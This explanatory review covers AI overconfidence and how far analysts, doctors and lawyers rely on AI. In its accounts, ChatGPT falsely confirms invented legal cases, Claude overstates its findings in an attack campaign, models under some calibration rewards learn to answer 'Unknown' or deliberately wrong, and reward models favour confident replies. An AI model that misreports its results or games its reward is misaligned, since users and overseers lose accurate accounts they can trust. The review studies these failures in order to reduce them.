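The differences in the first and third rows could be due to chance. Bono concludes that analysts didn't automatically accept the agent's "malicious" verdicts. They did rely on its "not malicious" verdicts, which helped them with harmless emails but hurt them with malicious ones. When analysts saw the agent's verdict, they missed 46% of the malicious emails it had cleared, compared with 17% when they didn't see it.

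Some of this reliance was reasonable. The researchers had told analysts, correctly, that 95% of the agent's "not malicious" verdicts were right. The trial rewarded speed as well as accuracy, and gave 4 points for identifying a malicious email and 1 for a harmless one. For an email the agent had judged "not malicious", an analyst who answered without reading it would average 0.95 points by agreeing and 0.20 by answering "malicious".

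Whether the verdicts helped overall depends on how much worse a missed attack is than a false alarm. Each queue had 20 emails that the agent cleared, 19 of them harmless. On average, seeing the verdicts prevented about 4 false alarms per analyst (19 × 0.21) and added 0.29 missed attacks. The verdicts therefore did more harm than good on these emails if a missed attack is more than about 14 times as harmful as a false alarm. A missed attack that leads to a serious breach could easily be worse than that.

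In normal use, Microsoft's product closes the emails it judges harmless, and analysts never see them. Bono argues that this loses little because analysts mostly agree with the agent anyway. But just over half of those who saw a wrongly cleared email caught the error, and they could not have done so if the email had been closed automatically. Automatic closing does save time. Analysts found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute when the agent made no errors, and 3.1 times as many under more pessimistic assumptions. About 83% of the gain came from not having to look at the cleared emails.

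According to Bono, Microsoft's earlier research on its security assistants also found that people worked faster and more accurately with them. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025), a study outside Microsoft, 58 people without security expertise worked with an LLM. With its help, they raised fewer false alarms when looking for phishing emails and missed fewer attacks when looking for network intrusions. These benefits are compatible with the harm in Bono's trial, since advice that is usually right will improve average results while making its own errors harder to catch.

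### What analysts ask AI for

Security analysts rarely ask an AI for a verdict when they choose their own questions. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,090 questions that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire put to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. Only about 4% were requests for a judgement, such as "is it malicious". The largest group, 31%, were about computer commands, typically "what does this do?", and another 22% were requests for help with writing.

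Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts prefer to make the decision themselves, but the study's set-up may also have discouraged them from leaving it to GPT-4. The model had no access to the company's systems, and analysts weren't allowed to give it confidential data, so it often lacked the information needed for a sound verdict. Participation was voluntary, and one enthusiast sent about 600 of the questions.

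An analyst who asks only for an explanation may also get a judgement. GPT-4's answers about commands often included warnings about suspicious behaviour and recommendations for what to do next. The researchers had no data on whether the answers were right or changed anyone's decision.

The people Thurner and colleagues interviewed worried most about over-reliance. A security chief said that what SOCs fear had changed "from chasing ghosts to missed attacks". A few interviewees admitted that they didn't always check what an LLM told them. They blamed time pressure, tiredness, inexperience and what the researchers call presentation bias, meaning that a wrong explanation can still be coherent. One manager said that because the tool works, people skip one review and then another, until the LLM is making decisions that nobody noticed handing over.

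### Overconfident threat intelligence

Investigators also use threat intelligence, which is information about attackers, their methods and the software flaws they exploit. *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma, 2025) tested whether three LLMs from 2024 (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2) could extract such facts from 350 real reports. The reports averaged 3,009 words, whereas earlier studies had mostly used single sentences or paragraphs.

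Full reports often mention other groups and older attacks, and the models confused these with the attack in question. GPT-4o found 87% of the vulnerabilities it should have listed, but only 67% of those it listed were correct.

The researchers could measure calibration only for GPT-4o, using the probabilities it assigned to the words in its answers. For vulnerabilities, the expected calibration error was 0.28. If all of that error was overconfidence, GPT-4o was on average about 95% sure of answers that were right 67% of the time. Adding worked examples to the prompt made the answers more accurate but raised the calibration error to 0.35. Fine-tuning lowered the error to 0.18 for vulnerabilities but raised it from 0.25 to 0.48 for identifying the attack campaign.

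This overconfidence is in the model's probabilities, not its wording. It matters most when software uses those probabilities to accept or discard findings automatically. An overconfident model would then put false findings in the database, such as an attack attributed to the wrong group, and an analyst who later looked one up would see no sign of doubt.

### How a guess becomes a public statement

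Expressions of uncertainty can also be lost after a finding leaves the model. The essay *Confident and Wrong* calls this "confidence laundering". In its hypothetical example, the breach is contained and no customer data was accessed, according to an AI summary in the nineteenth hour of an incident. The chief executive approves a note to customers, and twelve hours later the summary turns out to be false. The essay argues that hedges are dropped at each handoff, until an inference that was 60% likely appears in a press release as a fact. It offers no real case or measurement.

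The mechanism is easy to picture. In this invented example, the AI had logs from only seven of the ten servers:

- **AI summary:** "Searches of the available logs found no sign that customer data left the network."
- **Analyst's note:** "No sign that customer data left the network."
- **Executive briefing:** "Customer data did not leave the network."
- **Public statement:** "Customer data is safe."

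Nobody lies, but the analyst shortens the sentence and drops the limit on what the AI searched. The executive then treats a lack of evidence as a finding, the same mistake GPT-4.1 made with empty searches. The essay adds that people under pressure are least likely to question good news, so a reassuring error may spread furthest.

AI could speed up the loss of hedges in incident notes by rewriting text as well as producing it. Over a fifth of the questions in Singh and colleagues' study asked for help with writing, including open-ended requests such as "make this better". If a model removes "appears to" from an incident note to improve the writing, it turns a tentative claim into a definite one. The study didn't check whether models made such changes.

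Combining several findings creates a further problem, even if every hedge survives. Suppose an incident report makes five claims, each 90% likely to be true:

1. The attacker got in with a stolen password.
2. The attacker reached only two servers.
3. No customer data left the network.
4. The team has removed the attacker's access.
5. The backups are clean.

If the claims are independent, the chance that all five are true is

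0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

so there is a 41% chance that the report contains at least one error. For the whole report to be 90% reliable, each claim would have to be about 98% likely.

Claims about one incident usually aren't independent. A single missing log could undermine three of them at once, which would concentrate errors in fewer reports. However the claims are related, if each of five is 90% likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is between 50% and 90%. A reader who sees five claims marked "very likely" may still conclude that the whole account is very likely right.

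### Invented packages, false bug reports and an overstated attack

Three documented cases show what plausible but false output has done outside the laboratory, or could do.

Programmers build software from packages, ready-made pieces of code that they download from public collections. LLMs sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. In *We Have a Package for You!* (2025), Spracklen and colleagues generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models and found that 19.7% of the packages the models recommended were invented. The rate was about 5% for commercial models and 22% for open ones. An attacker can register an invented name, fill the package with malicious code, and wait for someone to follow the AI's advice. This works only if models repeat the same invented names, and they often do. When the researchers reran prompts that had produced invented packages, 43% of the names came back in all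 ten repeats. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for newer ones, but even a rare invention is useful to an attacker if it recurs.

The volunteers who maintain curl, a data transfer tool that runs on billions of devices, received detailed, professional-looking reports of security flaws that didn't exist. People had written them with LLMs, partly in the hope of earning a reward. In July 2025 curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimated that about 20% of that year's reports were AI "slop" and that only about 5% of all reports described a real vulnerability. Three or four people spent between half an hour and three hours each on every report, so dismissing a false one took 1.5 to 12 hours of work, while an LLM could write one in a minute. The project stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026.

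The quality of AI-assisted reports has since risen sharply. In September 2025, a researcher using AI tools sent curl a list of possible problems that led to about 50 fixes. By April 2026, Stenberg said the slop had been replaced by a flood of real reports, many of them very good. They still took hours of his day, but they now described flaws worth fixing.

In the third case, the AI misled the attackers. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, and that a few of the attacks succeeded. Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, but it frequently overstated its findings. For example, it claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work and presented public information as a secret discovery. The attackers had to check its results, which Anthropic described as an obstacle to fully automated attacks.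 A defender whose AI claims to have removed an intruder also has to check. The account comes only from Anthropic. Models have become much better at hacking since then.

### Tone or plain error?

None of these cases shows that a confident tone added to the damage from the error itself. A line of code that loads an invented package has no tone and looks just like one that loads a real package. The false reports to curl were persuasive partly because they looked professional, but the maintainers would have had to check hesitant reports of serious flaws too. Bono's trial didn't separate tone from error either, because analysts saw the verdict as a bare label, with an explanation in a separate file, and nobody saw a hedged version of the same wrong answer.

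To show that a confident tone causes harm, a trial would have to give every analyst the same alerts, evidence and AI verdicts, including the same errors, and vary only the wording. One group might read "This is benign" and another "This is probably benign, but I couldn't check the login records." If the first group missed more attacks, the wording would be the cause. The hedges would have to come from a real system's own estimate of its uncertainty, not from a researcher who knows which answers are wrong.

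Such a trial would need about 375 analysts in each group to reliably detect a fall in missed attacks from 46% to 36%, with one planted error per analyst. Microsoft's whole trial had 167. Planting more errors would reduce the number of analysts needed but make the AI look less reliable than a real product.

The closest existing study varied the form of the explanation. Rajhans (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, had 12 analysts and 12 students with a security background triage simulated alerts with four kinds of display:

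| Display | Correct decisions | Workload (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence bar | 65% | 37.5 |
| Short written explanation | 71% | 42.1 |
| What would change the verdict | 78% | 58.3 |
| Confidence bar with optional explanation | 82% | 49.6 |

Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that novices sometimes accepted the written explanations uncritically. But the displays differed in how much information they gave as well as in how confident they sounded. Each person judged only four alerts with each display, and the study doesn't give the AI's error rate, so it can't show whether any display reduced overreliance.

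In *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026) report that few studies have examined how confidence displays affect analysts' decisions. Their own test was a simulation with no human participants. They assumed that analysts who saw poorly calibrated scores would escalate an alert only if its score was above 70%, so the simulated analysts missed more attacks. Thurner and colleagues propose, as future work, an experiment that varies confidence indicators, sources and reasoning.

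Experiments on general questions suggest that wording affects how much people rely on AI output, so a confident tone probably does some harm in a security operations center too, though how much is unknown. Professional analysts have other evidence to check, which may protect them, but they also have less time to check it, which may weaken that protection.

### The cost of too many warnings

A majority of Thurner and colleagues' interviewees thought that an LLM should err on the side of raising false alarms. Chowdhury and Tanvir give the standard formula for how far to go. If a missed attack costs M and a false alarm costs F, a SOC should escalate any alert whose chance of being an attack is above

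F/(F + M)

If a missed attack costs ten times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%.

Applied literally, the formula can require more review than a SOC can do. In the earlier example, 27 of the 9,000 closed alerts were attacks, a rate of 0.3%. At that rate, reviewing an average closed alert is worthwhile if a missed attack costs more than about 330 times as much as a false alarm. A serious breach can cost far more than 330 times a few minutes of an analyst's time, so by the formula the SOC should review all 9,000 alerts. At five minutes each, that would take 750 hours. The SOC has limited analyst time, and an hour spent on some doubtful alerts is unavailable for others.

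Hedges therefore have to flag enough real errors to justify the time analysts spend checking them. Suppose the AI marks 1,800 of its 9,000 closures as uncertain, which gives analysts 150 hours of extra checking. If the marks fall at random, they cover about 5 of the 27 missed attacks, and analysts spend about 28 hours for each attack they find. If the marks track errors well enough to cover 18, that falls to about 8 hours. Both estimates assume that analysts recognise every attack they review and stay alert through hundreds of false alarms. Alert fatigue, the declining attention that comes from too many alerts, makes this less likely.

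In Canale's simulation, an organisation grew tenfold while its analysts could still handle only ten false alarms a day. The share of attacks that one detection system found within that limit fell from 62% to 32%. A warning on every AI answer would also take up analysts' limited attention.

An AI system can resolve some doubts without involving an analyst. When important evidence is missing, Tsegai and colleagues' system identifies what it lacks and searches again before it decides. Specific gaps, such as "the login records for this server are missing", show the analyst or the AI where to look next, while an analyst can do little with "I'm not certain this is benign".

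## What do medicine and law show about trained professionals and confident AI?

Expertise reduces the harm from wrong AI advice but doesn't prevent it. When researchers gave radiologists wrong suggestions, the most experienced did better than beginners but still got more than half of those cases wrong. Doctors also do worse when they trust AI too little, because the best diagnostic systems now outperform them on hard simulated cases. Lawyers can catch an invented precedent by looking it up, yet courts around the world have recorded more than 2,300 cases in which someone relied on AI fabrications.

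### Radiologists who saw wrong suggestions

*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, takes its clearest estimate of automation bias from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious the image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

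| Radiologist's experience | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did almost equally well when the AI's suggestion was correct. Experience mattered mainly when the suggestion was wrong, so the value of experience depends on how often the AI makes mistakes. Based on the table, if the AI were wrong 5% of the time, very experienced radiologists would be right about 80% of the time and inexperienced ones about 77%. At the 30% error rate in the second part of the experiment, the figures would be 71% and 62%. A hospital with a good AI might therefore see little difference between its senior and junior staff until it had a kind of case that the AI handled badly.

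The harm is probably smaller than the drop in each row, because correct suggestions may have raised the scores in the first column. The radiologists never rated mammograms without a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how they would have done alone.

### Doctors trained to question AI

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested whether doctors trained in using language models would still be misled by their errors. The study ran in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

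| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the errors affected only those three, the loss on them was about twice as large, or 29 to 37 points for the first-choice diagnosis. The doctors would then have named the right diagnosis in roughly 54% to 62% of the flawed cases, so many of them evidently noticed the errors or never looked at the advice.

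The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped a good deal without being enough. It also had no group without AI, so part of the difference could come from losing good advice rather than receiving bad advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes an experiment that did include this baseline, in which 223 healthcare professionals were significantly less accurate with wrong AI advice than without AI. The review also reports that correct advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely, which presumably means ten times the odds (an increase from 50% to 91%, for example). It also cites evidence that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI advice more often than others do.

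A 2026 follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a remedy. It gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which were deliberately wrong. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with an accuracy rating and a red, amber or green light for each recommendation. Three language models from different families supplied the ratings. Doctors who saw this information scored 7.6 points higher than those who didn't (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

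So doctors can use warnings that tend to appear on wrong answers. But researchers inserted these errors, and other models may spot them more easily than the mistakes language models make naturally. If several models share a misconception about a rare disease, the doctor gets a wrong answer with a green light. The trial also can't separate the effect of the lights from that of the benchmark figure.

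None of these experiments varied how sure the AI sounded. *Augmentation or erosion* calls it plausible that fluent, assured language worsens automation bias, but notes that the studies it found hadn't tested this directly.

### What patients make of AI medical advice

Patients have less knowledge than trained professionals to help them spot a wrong answer. In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (2025), Shekar and colleagues showed 300 people answers to medical questions. Some answers came from doctors on an online health platform, and others came from a language model and had been sorted by physicians into high and low accuracy. Participants couldn't reliably tell the AI's answers from the doctors'. They rated the low-accuracy AI answers about as valid, trustworthy and complete as the doctors' answers, and many said they would follow advice that could have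 harmed them.

Participants rated the AI's high-accuracy answers above the doctors', so they may have been responding partly to thoroughness or polish, which doctors answering strangers online have little time for. The study also recorded only what people said they would do. Its main result still fits Kim and colleagues' experiment, in which laypeople accepted about two-thirds of the AI's wrong answers to medical questions when it expressed no uncertainty.

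### When ignoring the AI is the mistake

Doctors make many errors even when they don't use AI. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* cites an estimate that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable more than half a million people a year in the United States. Some of these patients would benefit if their doctors trusted a good AI system more.

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) found an early sign of underreliance in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. They randomly assigned 50 doctors to diagnose cases with or without a language model, in addition to their usual resources. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.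 The doctors who had the model may have overruled good suggestions, but they may also have asked it poor questions, which would call for better training in using it rather than more trust.

The possible gains have since grown. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes MAI-DxO, a system that works through a simulated case step by step, asking for information, ordering tests and revising its diagnosis. It correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Doctors scored 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and doctors 47%.

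Most of that advantage came from the underlying language model. *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 78.9% on the hard cases with only a short prompt, so Microsoft's system added about four points. The system added more with the newer GPT-5.5, raising the score from 72% to almost 87%.

The accuracy formula from Kim and colleagues' experiment, with f as the share of hard cases on which a doctor follows the system, gives a rough idea of what needless doubt would cost here:

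accuracy = f × 0.83 + (1 − f) × 0.36

Each ten-point fall in f means about 5 fewer correct diagnoses per 100 patients (0.1 × 0.47), and about 3 fewer per 100 in the emergency cases. A vague warning on every answer could do this much harm if it made doctors rely on their own judgement a little more often.

On the hard cases, a hedge that makes the doctor overrule the system improves accuracy only if the system's answer is less than about 36% likely to be right. But a doctor who sees a hedge can also order another test or call a specialist. If that settles the question, a hedge can be useful even when the answer is 70% likely to be right. The best wording for an uncertain diagnosis would therefore prompt a further test, as in "a biopsy would distinguish these two", and not simply lower trust.

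Real patients may benefit less than the simulation implies. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the study compared the system with individual doctors, not with the teams of specialists who would normally handle cases this hard. The study also did not measure treatment or outcomes. Microsoft plans to compare the system with doctors' assessments of real patients at a Boston hospital.

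*Study shows LLMs can diagnose ER patients more accurately than physicians* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that OpenAI's older o1 model, tested on real records, outperformed physicians and gave the right diagnosis, or one very close to it, in 67% of emergency cases at an early stage. In NPR's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026), Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, said the model probably wouldn't have done as well with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital.

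### Invented cases in court

In legal work, the best-documented AI error is citing a court decision that doesn't exist. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of legal decisions about AI-fabricated material. It held 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). In October, about two-thirds of the cases in it were from the United States, according to the legal software company Vaquill (2026). Charlotin says his coverage is best there because court records are easier to get.

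New cases seem to be falling. Charlotin logged 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second and 376 for the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. He credits better AI models and tools. But some of the fall may disappear as late reports arrive. The 2026 figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 in late December 2025, so Charlotin has apparently added more than 200 older cases since then.

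The database provides less evidence about trained professionals than its size suggests. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that most of the cases involve people representing themselves. The database also counts only fabrications that somebody noticed and a court wrote about, and nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings there were in total. Charlotin himself doesn't think there are many hallucination cases, "all things considered".

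Lawyers have made the mistake too. In a £16 million London dispute between two Nigerian oil companies, a barrister based an argument on a ruling that an AI had invented and attributed to a senior judge. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) describes research by journalists who found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026, including this one, with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems. The barrister Matthew Lee's longer-running count, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), reached 100 in October, but it covers the whole United Kingdom and includes suspected cases.

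Specialised tools reduce hallucinations but don't eliminate them. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research products that search a database before they answer. Those products are now a few generations old.

Courts have responded with warnings, fines and new rules. According to Charlotin, a person without a lawyer got a warning for citing three fabricated cases before a California labour board in December 2025. UNC Law Library reports that one US state's court rules now require filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited".

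### The lawyer who asked ChatGPT if its cases were real

The first widely reported case was *Mata v. Avianca*. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in New York over a knee injury from a serving cart. Avianca argued that he had sued too late. In March 2023 his lawyers answered with a brief that cited several earlier decisions supporting their position, but Avianca's lawyers replied that they couldn't find those decisions.

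One of Mata's lawyers, Steven Schwartz, had got the cases from ChatGPT. He had asked the chatbot whether one of them was real, and it answered yes. It also replied that the others were real and could be found in reputable legal databases. When the judge, Kevin Castel, ordered the lawyers to produce the decisions, they filed text that ChatGPT had written. They admitted the truth only later. In June, Castel wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" and fined them $5,000.

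Schwartz tried to check by asking the system that had made the error. Its second answer added confidence but no evidence. A search of any of the databases it named would have exposed the problem in minutes.

### Why a citation sounds certain

One case ChatGPT invented was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019). The citation gives the parties, the volume and page of a series of law reports, the court and the year. A reader who sees these details naturally assumes that the writer had the decision in front of them, even without a word such as "definitely".

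When a person writes a legal citation, it is usually safe to assume that the case exists. Inventing a convincing citation takes some effort, and a lawyer who does it risks their career because anyone can look it up. A language model can produce a convincing citation as easily as any other text. It has learned what citations look like, and the format is equally precise whether or not the case exists. Lawyers can hedge their reading of a ruling, but the conventional citation format has no place to express doubt about details such as the page number.

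A citation can also make readers less likely to check a claim, because knowing that they could verify it may feel nearly as good as having verified it.

Quotation marks send the same kind of signal, because readers expect the words inside them to be exact. Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, describes *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over the advance payment of legal fees. In January 2026, the defendants told the court that the plaintiffs' brief contained fabricated quotations and invented legal claims. The next day, the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted using an AI tool to revise the brief without checking the citations, and filed a corrected version. The lawyer had removed the quotation marks, but the brief described the cases just as inaccurately, so the defendants had to write to the court again.

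The correction replaced false quotations with false paraphrases, which are harder to catch. A search for the exact words would show that a quotation is fake, but detecting a misleading paraphrase requires reading the decision. As AI tools invent fewer cases, misleading paraphrases may become a larger share of the remaining errors.

### Can anyone check, and who pays if they don't?

Medicine and law differ in how easily people can check an AI's answer, how soon they discover an error, and who suffers from it.

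| | Wrong diagnosis | Invented citation |
|---|---|---|
| Checking | May need another test, a second opinion or time | Takes minutes in a legal database |
| Discovery | When the patient fails to improve, or never | Often within days or weeks, when the opponent looks for the case |
| Cost | Falls mainly on the patient | Falls on the client, the opponent, the court and, if caught, the lawyer |

Medicine looks worse on all three. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to AI when its output is harder to check. A radiologist has no database in which to look up the right reading of a mammogram. A missed tumour may not be noticed for months, and by then nobody may connect it with an AI's suggestion. In court, an opponent has the means and a strong motive to find the error.

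But easy checking protects people only if someone does it in time. The lawyers in *Mata* could have learned with one search that they were citing cases that didn't exist. Instead, their opponents had to search for the cases and then explain to a judge that they weren't real. The fines are meant to shift that work back to the person best placed to do it. They can't do much when a lawyer misdescribes a real case and neither the opponent nor the judge reads it closely, and the losing side may then never learn why it lost.

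AI errors are easier to discover in law than in medicine, so they are also easier to count. Charlotin could list more than 2,000 cases because a false citation leaves a permanent record that anyone can check. When a doctor accepts a wrong AI suggestion, the chart looks the same as it would after any other misdiagnosis. The lack of a similar list for medicine is therefore not evidence that AI misleads doctors less often than lawyers.

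Law and medicine also need different things from an AI. A legal tool can show the passage it relies on, so the user can check the answer against it without knowing the model's confidence. A doctor facing an uncertain diagnosis often has no such passage to read. The system's stated confidence then has to be accurate, because it may be the only clue to whether another test is worth ordering.

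## How can a model be trained to state confidence that matches its accuracy?

During training, developers can score both a model's answer and its stated confidence. In the best-known experiment, this nearly eliminated miscalibration on the kind of question used in training and roughly halved it on unfamiliar ones, with little effect on accuracy. It is harder to train a model to be less confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones, or to express its estimates in words that readers interpret as intended.

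### A reward that includes confidence

Many current models learn to reason through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers software can check. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Like an ordinary accuracy test, this encourages guessing, and a model gets the same reward however certain it sounds.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a penalty based on the Brier score. Their model works through a problem, gives an answer, considers what could be wrong with it and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. Its reward is then

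right answer: 1 − (1 − q)²

wrong answer: 0 − q²

Suppose the answer has probability p of being right. The average reward is

p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The subtracted term is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. The model therefore gets its highest average score, p², by stating its true chance of being right. If that chance is 70%, stating 70% scores 0.49 on average, stating 50% scores 0.45, and stating 100% scores 0.40.

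Greater accuracy still increases a candid model's average reward, which is p². Improving its chance of being right from 70% to 80% raises that average from 0.49 to 0.64. A deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence would be perfectly calibrated, but the model can't gain by it, because the reward is 0 and an honest attempt never averages less than 0.

### Results on familiar and unfamiliar questions

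Damani and colleagues at MIT trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the facts to answer with confidence. They then tested it on similar questions and on six datasets it had not been trained on, covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense.

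| | Accuracy | Calibration error (ECE) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| **HotpotQA** | | | |
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Usual reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| **Six unfamiliar sets** | | | |
| Before training | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Usual reward | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Calibration reward | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

*Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”*, MIT EECS's own account of the work, highlights a fall in calibration error of "up to 90 percent". That matches the HotpotQA result, but on the unfamiliar sets the error fell by just over half. The model's confidence there was still off by 21 points on average, which makes it a poor guide to whether an answer is correct.

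MIT EECS also quotes one of the researchers as saying ordinary training "actively hurts" calibration. The table supports this only for unfamiliar questions. On HotpotQA, ordinary training lowered calibration error from 0.53 to 0.37 because the model became much more accurate.

The reward mattered more than the instruction to think about uncertainty. When the researchers gave the ordinarily trained model the same instruction, its error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the calibration-trained model to skip the analysis, its error rose to 0.09, but its responses were less than half as long. A developer who wants short answers could accept the higher error.

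The main alternative is to train a second model to predict when the first is right. In the same experiment, this method had an error of 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on the unfamiliar sets, nearly as low as with the calibration reward. But it requires running two large models instead of one.

In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) reran the MIT method on three models trained on mathematics. The method again reduced calibration error on unfamiliar questions by about half, to between 0.20 and 0.28. Its effect on accuracy varied more. On mathematics, two of the models were 0.6 and 2.0 points less accurate than with the usual reward, and the third was 7.4 points less accurate. All of these models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the leading commercial systems, so the results may not hold for those systems.

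### Rewards that teach a model to give up

Small changes to the reward can make the method fail. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained small models with several versions of the reward. When they removed the reward for correct answers and kept only the Brier penalty, accuracy fell to almost zero. The models learned to answer wrongly and express no confidence, which is the easiest way to be calibrated.

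Doubling the penalty causes a subtler problem. A candid model then earns, on average,

p − 2p(1 − p) = 2p² − p

which is negative whenever p is below 50%. The model can earn 0 by writing "Unknown" with 0% confidence, so it gains by giving up on any question it would probably get wrong. On the hardest of three groups of modified HotpotQA questions, accuracy was 20.3% with the normal penalty and 9.6% with the doubled one. On one mathematics set it fell to nearly zero even for the easy problems.

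This model answered "Unknown" to questions it could sometimes answer correctly. A developer might want some abstention, but a user who saw "Unknown" would get neither the answer nor its chance of being right, which might be 40%, for example.

Tan and colleagues also connect these rewards to the penalties for wrong answers that Kalai and colleagues recommend for tests. Each of those penalties, t/(1 − t) points, corresponds to a confidence threshold t. Averaging the scores over every threshold from 0 to 1, with a weight of 2(1 − t) on each, gives exactly the MIT reward:

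right answer: ∫₀^q 2(1 − t) dt = 1 − (1 − q)²

wrong answer: −∫₀^q 2t dt = −q²

Training with the calibration reward is therefore like taking Kalai and colleagues' exam at every possible penalty at once. A developer can also give some penalties more weight than others, which might suit a hospital that prefers a model to err towards underconfidence. Tan and colleagues designed some rewards that punish overconfidence more than underconfidence and others that do the reverse, and in most of their experiments the trained models leaned in the expected direction.

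### Reward models that prefer high confidence

The calibration reward requires a known correct answer, and much of what people ask chatbots has none. For advice, essays and conversation, developers rely on the reward models used in RLHF. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) showed that these reward models favour replies that state high confidence, even when those replies are bad.

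In one experiment, researchers took pairs of replies from a standard test of reward models, each with a better and a worse reply, and added a line such as "Confidence: 2". The number was random, from 0 to 3 for low confidence or 7 to 10 for high. When two copies of the same reply differed only in this number, the reward models consistently preferred the copy with the higher number, whether the reply was the better or the worse of its pair. When the better reply had low confidence and the worse one had high confidence, the reward models picked the worse reply much more often than before.

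The prompt in these tests had asked for a confidence rating. Without that request the preference was weaker, but it was still there.

Leng and colleagues tried two corrections. In one, they trained the reward model further on replies with random confidence numbers, so that it learned to prefer high confidence on good replies and low confidence on bad ones. In the other, they left the reward model alone and removed the confidence line before scoring the reply. They then adjusted the score r using its difference from the recent average, m, and the stated confidence s, on a scale from 0 to 1:

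adjusted reward = r + 2(r − m)(s − 0.5)

Suppose the average score is 1. A good reply that scores 2 gets a final score of 3 if the model stated full confidence and 1 if it stated none. A poor reply that scores 0 gets −1 at full confidence and 1 at none, so confidence in a poor reply now lowers the final score.

The table shows results for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions about common sense.

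| | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLHF | 76.4% | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| Corrected reward model | 77.1% | 0.12 | 0.56 |
| Adjusted score | 77.0% | 0.05 | 0.58 |

Both corrections improved calibration without reducing accuracy, but neither made the model better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. They also reduced overconfidence only slightly where it was worst. When the same model had to answer school mathematics problems without showing its working, it got about 11% right after ordinary RLHF and stated roughly 99% confidence. With the adjusted score, it got 10% right and stated about 91%.

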